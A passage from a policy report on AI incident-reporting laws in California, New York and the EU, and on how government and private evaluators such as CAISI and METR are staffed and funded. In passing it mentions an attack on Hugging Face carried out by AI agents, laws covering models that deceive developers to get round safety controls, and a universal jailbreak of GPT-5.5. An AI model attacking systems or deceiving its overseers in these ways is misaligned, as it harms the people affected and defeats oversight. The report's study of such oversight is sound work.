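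| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Recipient's resources | Not reported | Two positions and $618,000 a year, as proposed | Not reported |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The deadline is much stricter than California's. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

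Which incidents a law requires developers to report matters more than how quickly they must report them. A Cal OES official told state legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get round safety controls, but not when this happens in an evaluation. A developer could therefore have met every deadline in SB 53 without reporting the most serious AI incident of the year to the state.

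New York's shorter deadline would probably not have changed this. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the RAISE Act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

A spokesperson for Cal OES defended the narrow trigger, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable up to a point, because a small office that has to read about every minor fault may overlook a serious one. But the Hugging Face attack was not a minor fault, and a law could ask for a one-page notice of near misses and reserve the full investigation for cases of harm.

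EU law may cover more incidents, since a cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is injured. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but future incidents may not be. TNW identifies two gaps: unintended behaviour with no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline, and the duties under Article 55 begin only when a company puts a model on the market. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that was never on sale, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was. If all of them had run on the internal model, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the attack at all.

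#### What the recipients can do

The California figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which sets out the governor's proposals for 2026–27. The two Cal OES positions are for setting up a way to receive incident reports and companies' summaries of their risk assessments. The governor also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53. In March, committee staff recommended that legislators leave both items open for now, so the final sums may differ.

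Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites reports from the public as well as from developers. Two people work about 4,000 hours a year, so if sorting each report takes an hour, they could handle about 11 a day if they did nothing else. They could not investigate a case like the attack on Hugging Face. The model time METR and Redwood used would have cost nearly two-thirds of the office's proposed allocation, and Cal OES would also have needed OpenAI's records.

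New York has paired its reporting office with a research centre at Binghamton University, for which the state announced $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. That could give DIGIT technical help that Cal OES seems to lack. New York's Attorney General has also announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

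Neither state will publish the reports as they arrive, and both have exempted them from public-records laws. In California, Cal OES will write an anonymised summary once a year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to include details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But an annual summary comes too late to warn other developers, who found their own breaches within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

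The US government has asked for faster reporting. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents. A single federal process would save companies from filing several reports about one event, if its trigger were wider than California's.

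### Lessons from aviation and software

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

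Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff send NASA confidential reports of near misses and mistakes. Analysts remove the names, look for patterns and issue warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. People have little reason to fear NASA because it can't punish them, and the waiver encourages them to report.

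This costs little per report. Published estimates from around 2000 put the budget at about $2 million a year for some 30,000 reports, or roughly $67 each. The system has since grown to about 100,000 reports a year, which would cost about $6.7 million at the same cost per report, before adjusting for inflation.

AI incidents would take more work to report than aviation ones. A pilot can describe a near miss in a page or two, while the Hugging Face investigators had billions of tokens of records and no human witness to most of the events. The incentive to report would also be weaker. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid losing a licence, but AI researchers have no licence to lose, and a waiver of penalties would not help someone who fears being fired. Aviation's separation of the body that receives reports from the one that punishes would transfer best to AI. California and New York have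 assigned the receiving of reports to state government offices, one of which, DIGIT, also oversees compliance.

A backlog builds up when reports outgrow the staff who process them, as happened with the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs with federal money, gives each known flaw a number. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then adds details such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects. Companies and researchers published about 40,000 new entries in 2024. NIST sharply reduced its analysis in February of that year, and within months more than 10,000 entries were awaiting analysis. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and the government extended it at the last moment.

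An AI reporting system could end up with a similar backlog if a law required more incidents to be reported without paying for more analysts. Flaws in models are also harder to catalogue than flaws in ordinary software. A software flaw usually affects particular versions, and anyone with a copy can check whether an update has removed it. A model's flaw may appear in only one attempt out of a thousand, and correcting it can require more training, which may change other behaviour. If the model is internal, as in the Hugging Face attack, people outside the company can't check whether the flaw exists or has been fixed.

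### Voluntary incident databases

The public can already look up AI incidents in voluntary databases. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies on volunteers and editors to collect cases, mostly from news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically searches the news for cases. The European Commission (2025) wants its own monitoring to match the OECD's reporting framework where possible, which would make the two easier to combine.

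Both databases are cheap ways to collect examples, and they show researchers what kinds of harm have occurred. They are poor guides to how often harm occurs, because the number of entries depends on what journalists write about. A rise in entries may mean that AI is doing more damage or that journalists have become more interested in it. The databases could not have included the May visa applications until Anthropic disclosed them in October. Near misses inside companies will rarely appear unless somebody leaks them.

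Incidents with open-weight models may be even harder to count. Matias and Zhang argue that these models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite work from June in which University of Toronto researchers showed that an attacker could use locally run models to build a worm, a program that copies itself between devices, and that this worm could change its tactics along the way. Victims of such a worm could report it through California's or New York's portal, but they might not know that an AI model was involved, and officials reading their reports would have no company to ask for records.

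## How much would a government testing body cost?

A government can employ people to do much of this work, from writing tests to investigating incidents. The most detailed public estimate of the cost is for CAISI, the US testing body within NIST. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the estimate in 2026, after Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

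The think tank put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, at about $15 million. Congress had provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their computer systems. A limited version of the body would need $26 million a year, and one able to do all the relevant tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

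### From one salary to $84 million

The estimate starts with an annual salary of $195,200, the top rate of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in the Washington area in 2025. Multiplying it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone gives about $351,000 per post, or $176 an hour over 2,000 working hours. This is somewhat more than the $150 used earlier for skilled work.

The Institute for Progress sorts CAISI's tasks into four groups and gives a cost for each. Dividing these costs by $351,000 gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 posts, so the four sums seem to cover staff and nothing else. Three percentages then turn the staff bill into a budget:

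total = staff × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

Overheads add 10% to the staff bill. Contracts and grants then add 10% of that subtotal, and computing adds 8% of it. A total of $84 million therefore covers a staff bill of $64.7 million, enough for 184 posts, and a computing budget of $5.7 million.

| Item | Cost ($ million) | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
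| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff (implied) | 12.7 | 36 |
| Overheads | 6.5 | |
| Contracts and grants | 7.1 | |
| Computing | 5.7 | |
| Total | 84.0 | 184 |

The 36 leadership and support posts are one for every four people in the other teams. The Institute for Progress describes ratios of about one for every six to ten people, which would give only 15 to 25 posts and a total of $74 million to $79 million. The difference might arise because leadership posts are counted separately.

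Nearly half of the staff in the four groups would build tests and standards. They would work on questions such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor, a hidden way to control or sabotage it. The 39 people in the third group would run the tests, read the transcripts and study how other countries use AI, partly with the intelligence agencies.

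At the same rates, the cheaper, limited body would have 57 posts. It could test new models for the most serious risks and hold two meetings a year with outside experts and companies. The events of 2026 made incident reporting urgent, but this body would contribute very little to a planned centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks, and it could not work AI incidents into industry standards.

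### Assumptions behind the estimate

The Institute for Progress assumes the same salary for all 184 posts. It acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to pay above the normal federal limit. If 30 of those posts cost twice as much as assumed, the total would rise by about $14 million, to $98 million.

The 1.8 multiplier may make the estimate too high. It is the ratio of internal spending to salaries in NIST's accounts, so it probably already includes some of the overheads that the model adds as a separate 10%. Without that 10%, the total would be about $76 million.

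A more doubtful assumption is that CAISI's tests could "run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the people who built them for other work. That might be true of some tests for backdoors or propaganda, but tests of advanced abilities have needed major changes sooner. METR removed or changed two-fifths of its original tasks within a year, and OpenAI had to replace a cybersecurity test as soon as a model scored 100% on it. CAISI would probably need most of its 70 test builders permanently, and would have to hire more to run many more tests.

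The $84 million also leaves out work done by other agencies and by companies. The Institute for Progress expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Those departments would need their own staff for this, so the total cost to the government would be higher. The institute assigns few people to general tests of ability because companies already do those well.

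The estimate is also part of the Institute for Progress's campaign for Congress to raise CAISI's budget, and the institute lists several other ways to fund it. It consulted people at evaluation organisations, some of which could win contracts from a larger CAISI, and compared CAISI's staffing with that of UK AISI and others. It shows its method, though, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate the total.

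### Would the computing money be enough?

A computing budget of $5.7 million is plenty for short tests. At the prices worked out earlier, running 71 cybersecurity tasks five times each costs about $3,600 per model. But a suite of 50 week-long tasks would cost about $250,000 per model, so the budget would pay for only about 23 runs of the suite. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to regularly test American and foreign models, both open and closed. If CAISI tested 100 models a year, it would have $57,000 for each.

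CAISI could avoid some of this cost. Developers often give evaluators free use of their models, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation, although the size of the test then depends on how much use the company allows. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that CAISI has assessed, can run on rented processors. Renting eight H100s continuously for a year would cost about $175,000 at Hugging Face's assumed price.

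The budget model's weakness is that it sets computing at a fixed share of staff costs and overheads, although the need depends on how many AI models CAISI tests and how long the tasks are. In the Hugging Face investigation, model time cost more than five times as much as three investigators' full-time work for four weeks. At 8% of the base, the computing budget is $5.7 million, which would let CAISI screen most new models and test perhaps a dozen of them on very long tasks. Raising the share to 25% would provide $17.8 million and bring the total budget to $96 million.

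### A fighter jet and a British institute

The Institute for Progress points out that $84 million would buy about one F-35A fighter, or fund the Department of War for slightly less than an hour (its $831 billion annual budget is about $95 million an hour). The sum is small for the federal government, but CAISI would need it every year, while the jet is a one-off purchase. Neither comparison supports the claim that CAISI would be an "exceptional return on investment", because the Institute for Progress doesn't estimate the return.

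The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That seems too high. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million, so the $850 million estimate would require a US government budget more than ten times Britain's. US federal spending, at around $7 trillion a year, is closer to four times British public spending, which gives about $330 million. Including state and local spending would raise that figure, though probably not to $850 million. The think tank may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

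A government's size is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because a test of GPT-6.2 Astra takes about as much work in London as in Washington. UK AISI's actual budget is a more useful comparison, since the institute does much of what CAISI is supposed to do. That budget is close to the $84 million estimate, but it isn't fully independent support, because the Institute for Progress used UK AISI's staffing to check its figures.

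Britain gets a good deal of public work for the money it spends on UK AISI, which maintains the free Inspect testing framework, publishes research on how token limits change results, and tests models before release. In April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If one person did this at $150 an hour, their time would cost $900. Most of the cost comes from employing such people all year so that they are available when a developer offers access.

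In the same case, a larger budget would not have removed the main limits on testing. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the weakness, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. It needed access to that version and time for a second round, and OpenAI had no obligation to provide either or to act on the results.

### What Congress has offered

In the United States, Congress usually funds a body in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the body may do and how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation provides the money. In the 2026 appropriation, according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which at most $10 million was for CAISI.

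For 2027, the president requested $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of advanced models, assessments of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. This is close to the think tank's figure for a limited body. The administration prepared the request before the release of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the president's request. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman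 also supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

The table converts these sums into posts and computing with the Institute for Progress's formula. The posts include support staff.

| Annual sum | Source of the figure | Implied posts | Implied computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | Appropriation and loan together | 33 | $1.0 million |
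| $20 million | House bill | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, fully equipped body | 184 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 219 | $6.8 million |

None of the 2027 proposals had become law by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill with $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and lists no separate sum for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ gives NIST's 2026 total as $1.85 billion. If the two figures cover the same things, CAISI would be competing for a share of a much smaller budget.

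Congress had passed no regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October. It relied on a stopgap that runs to 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports for military construction. In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may now have a third less money than in the year whose funding the Institute for Progress considered inadequate.

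A second loan looks unlikely to help much. Both chambers propose only $5 million for the entire Technology Modernization Fund in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of new investments in 2024 and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025. CAISI may have to repay its loan out of later budgets, depending on the loan's terms.

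The administration could increase CAISI's budget without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST can move roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for servers or secure rooms but is poorly suited to paying permanent staff. Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. CAISI might then depend partly on donations from the companies whose models it tests.

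### Directors, publications and a new name

CAISI has also had problems that more money would not solve. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when the organisation was still called the AI Safety Institute (CNA, *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*). In April 2026, the government hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and removed him within days. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, reports at the time suggested that he was removed because of his work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

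Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director.

A vacancy at the top makes CAISI's other spending less effective. Specialists have less reason to leave well-paid jobs for a body whose leadership and purpose keep changing, and an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to negotiate with developers. The House bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too. If the limit is low, CAISI could be unable to hire the people it needs even with more money.

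The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI had earlier published assessments of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, although NDTV notes that it revealed little about its methods. Other evaluators can't check or reuse unpublished tests, and the public can't tell whether the government found a problem. Officials can still use these tests, and some details of cyber or biological tests have to stay secret. But publishing a summary adds little to the cost of a test and makes it useful to many more people.

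By November the body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded body that can't publish unwelcome findings would be a poor check on developers.

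CAISI has also had a problem with influence. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities among federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but the White House did not name CAISI as a participant. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluations or hiring outsiders. One answer is that a government body can use classified information about weapons and attacks, which private evaluators usually can't see. CAISI needs both a clear assignment and money to do that work.

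### Thirty days to review a model

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals. Officials therefore can't know in advance how many models they will have to test.

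The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory for the models it covers. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each model before its release, and again after substantial changes. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

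Nobody seems to have published a budget for these reviews, but a simple formula gives the number that would be under way at once:

reviews under way = models submitted per month × length of a review in months

Four companies released eight models between 9 and 18 November. If developers submitted that many every month, and each review took a month and six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the government would need 48 reviewers. At the Institute for Progress's rates, including overheads, contracts and computing, they would cost about $22 million a year. If every review took the full 60 days, the government would need 96 reviewers and about $44 million a year. The law might cover only some of those eight models, but repeat reviews of modified models would add work.

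CAISI could not do this on its present budget. Its 22 implied posts, including support staff, would make fewer than four teams of six. The 39 people the $84 million plan assigns to monitoring and running tests could form six teams, but only if they gave up their other work. The bill gives the reviews to the NSA, which already has people with security clearances. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviewers. The NSA would probably still need more AI specialists, and it would compete with CAISI and the developers to hire them.

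Staffing matters especially because the bill also lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, which is a real concern given that the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos for nearly three weeks in June. But an understaffed reviewer would let models through untested, most likely in the busiest months. Even with an average of eight models a month, five could arrive in one week, so the reviewer would need some spare staff or an arrangement to borrow them from other agencies.

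Congress may add more duties after the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned revision of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A group of business leaders wants the government to have the power to halt the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. An official who stopped a release would have to defend the decision to the company and perhaps in court, which would take lawyers, records and tests that another laboratory can repeat. The Institute for Progress based its $84 million figure on the tasks in the 2025 AI Action Plan, before any of these proposals were made.

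## Who does the outside evaluation now, and who pays for it?

Because CAISI is so small, private organisations do much of the outside testing of American models. Most of these organisations are non-profits with at most a few dozen staff. CNBC (2026) reported in October that they had attracted little attention until about two months earlier. The promises of embedded access and the White House accord then drew attention to them.

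### Small organisations with uneven incomes

METR is a non-profit funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. Even so, the commitments are far more than METR had hoped for. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

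METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

Vals AI is a for-profit start-up that builds tests of industry-specific work. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will presumably want a return, so unlike METR, it needs paying customers.

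Epoch AI, the non-profit behind the FrontierMath benchmark, depends heavily on one charity, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The funder list on Epoch AI's *Support us* page includes five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, totalling about $34.6 million. Much of this money pays for research on AI trends rather than testing. One grant of $2.7 million, for example, is for a public tracker of data centres.

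Grants can also stop abruptly. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The newsletter is unsigned and elsewhere gives inconsistent figures for how much Coefficient Giving has given away, so Redwood's figures need checking against the tax filings. If they are right, its remaining assets would have lasted a little over two years at the 2024 rate of spending. The low revenue in 2024 may also just mean that a large earlier grant covered several years.

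| Evaluator | Legal form | Staff | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Fewer than 50 full-time | About $71 million committed in six months of 2026 |
| Vals AI | For-profit start-up | About 30 | $40 million raised in August 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Not reported | $22.7 million grant in October 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Not reported | $22,060 revenue in 2024 |
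| Accenture (Faculty) | Part of a consulting company | Not reported | At least $1 billion expected over five years |

CNBC names Apollo Research and Transluce alongside METR as leading evaluators but gives no income or headcount for either. This is a serious gap because both have agreements to examine OpenAI's work.

### Why METR struggles to hire

More money might not help METR test more models soon. According to Business Standard, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funds but was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent. This was before the $71 million in commitments, when METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

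Other advertisements offer similar sums. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post, gives a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks.

The new $71 million would pay for roughly 113 years of one researcher's work. This assumes that each researcher costs $630,000 a year, which is a base salary of $350,000, the middle of the range for researchers, multiplied by the 1.8 that the Institute for Progress used to cover other employment costs. The money would fund a staff of 50 for more than two years, and METR would have to more than double in size to spend it in one.

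These salaries also mean that $150 an hour, the rate used so far for skilled work, is too low for this kind of specialist. With the same multiplier, METR's salary range for researchers comes to $225 to $405 an hour. A team of six working for four months, as Apollo's will at OpenAI, would cost $900,000 to $1.6 million at METR's rates instead of $600,000.

Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that fundraising held back METR's recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR's *Careers* page now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot. A lack of money can also cause delay indirectly if a small staff has to spend its time interviewing. METR's applicants may go through several interviews, a work test and a trial of about two days.

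METR has still grown. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put METR's staff at 30 in April 2026, and by autumn METR's website listed 27 technical and six operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team. The six researchers embedded at Anthropic are equivalent to more than a fifth of those technical staff. If each of the six developers that signed the White House accord took a team that size, they would need 36 people, more than METR's whole technical staff.

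Higher salaries at METR might draw people away from Apollo or Redwood without enlarging the field. Hiring from developers would enlarge it but would also strengthen the complaint that evaluators and developers are too close. Training new evaluators avoids both problems but takes longer. Donors who want more testing within a year may therefore get more by funding shared software, processors or a less wealthy evaluator than by adding to METR's reserves.

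### What developers disclose about their own spending

Developers publish little about what they spend on evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring. The occasional figures they release, such as OpenAI's $50,000 bounty or the share of computing it used for safety checks in some launches, aren't enough to work out a budget.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, the largest published sum. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. Anthropic says the money is for "building capacity in this area" but doesn't break it down into staff, computing and other costs. Accenture is free to work with other developers, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes, so some of its $1 billion may pay for people who never test an Anthropic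 model. Because the $1 billion is only an expectation, neither company would necessarily break a contract by spending less.

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $45 million a year. The move is evidence of a change in priorities, but the figure is a poor basis for estimating Anthropic's safety budget because it doesn't show how many of the engineers test models or monitor their use. An engineer working on reliability might spend the year preventing outages, which doesn't help determine whether a model is dangerous. The figure also leaves out how many people already did such work, how long the move will last and whether Anthropic will replace the engineers in its product teams.

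An accountant would need a few days to compile a developer's staff numbers, computing costs and payments to outsiders for each of the four activities. If developers published these figures, investors and governments could see whether spending on tests grows as fast as spending on models. A single annual figure for each activity would reveal little about any particular model, though developers might object that competitors would learn something from the totals.

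### Seven ways to pay

Whoever pays an evaluator may influence what it tests and how it reports the results. The risk is greatest when the same company pays the evaluator, chooses it and controls its access to the model.

| Method | Example | Who chooses the evaluator? | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR, Epoch AI | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers choose whom to admit | Donors may own part of a developer |
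| Fee from the developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The evaluator wants more work |
| Donated computing credits | METR's study of the Hugging Face attack | The developer | The developer can limit or withdraw them |
| Pooled industry fund | The proposed AI Assessment Fund | Whoever runs the fund | The companies that pay may all prefer mild findings |
| Levy | Nuclear regulation; none found for AI | A public authority | Companies lobby over the rate and the rules |
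| Public contract | METR's work for the European AI Office | A government body | Officials may want findings that suit their policy |
| Insurance | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | The insurer, or a customer with its approval | The insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover |

Fees paid by the developer are the easiest funding method to start. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor may worry after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel because of a finding would reduce this pressure, though the evaluator would still hope for a renewal.

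According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments but accepts free credits, which can be worth a lot. The $400,000 of model time in the Hugging Face investigation equals about 3% of METR's contributions for 2024. METR could now afford to pay for much of this itself, since ten investigations of that size would cost $4 million. Paying would remove one form of dependence for models on public sale, but unreleased models have no list price.

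Philanthropy gives an evaluator the most freedom from developers, but the money depends on a few donors' plans. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would organize the first contributions from its founding members. A pooled fund makes it harder for one developer to punish an evaluator, because the others keep paying. But if the Forum's members ran the fund and chose the evaluators together, they might still avoid those that all of them found troublesome.

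Anthropic also says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". If the fund were voluntary, companies could use the results without contributing, or leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy avoids this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget through fees from those it regulates and assigns the inspectors itself.

A levy of just 0.1% of revenue would fund the fully equipped CAISI if the AI developers paying it had $84 billion in combined revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would owe $500,000. A levy on revenue is easier on smaller companies than a fixed fee, although some developers with very capable models have little revenue and would pay little.

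Public contracts take the choice of evaluator away from the developer and don't require a new tax. They suit specific work, such as METR's advice to the European AI Office, but an evaluator that depends on them is exposed to the political problems CAISI has had.

Insurers may pay for tests because misjudging a risk costs them money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is one of the few businesses trying to fund AI testing this way. Suppose an insurer covers up to $50 million of a customer's losses. A $250,000 test is worth buying if it lets the insurer avoid more than a 0.5% chance of paying out in full. But the insurer loses the same $50 million whether the damage is $60 million or $5 billion. Insurance is therefore a plausible way to fund tests of customer-service agents and other business products, but a weak way to fund tests for the catastrophic risks that METR studies.

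### Shared donors and colleagues

Evaluators that take no money from developers may still not be independent if both have the same backers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the September open letter on embedded evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three.

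One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. The open letter also lists Dattani as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Another example is Page Hedley, head of the standards group Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds help support METR.

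Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good and has long been interested in risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that set up the groups inspecting those companies. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He doubts that having a non-profit between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence.

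METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. The rules were once looser. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such donations stayed below half of METR's funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports on companies any conflict of interest that it can't mitigate.

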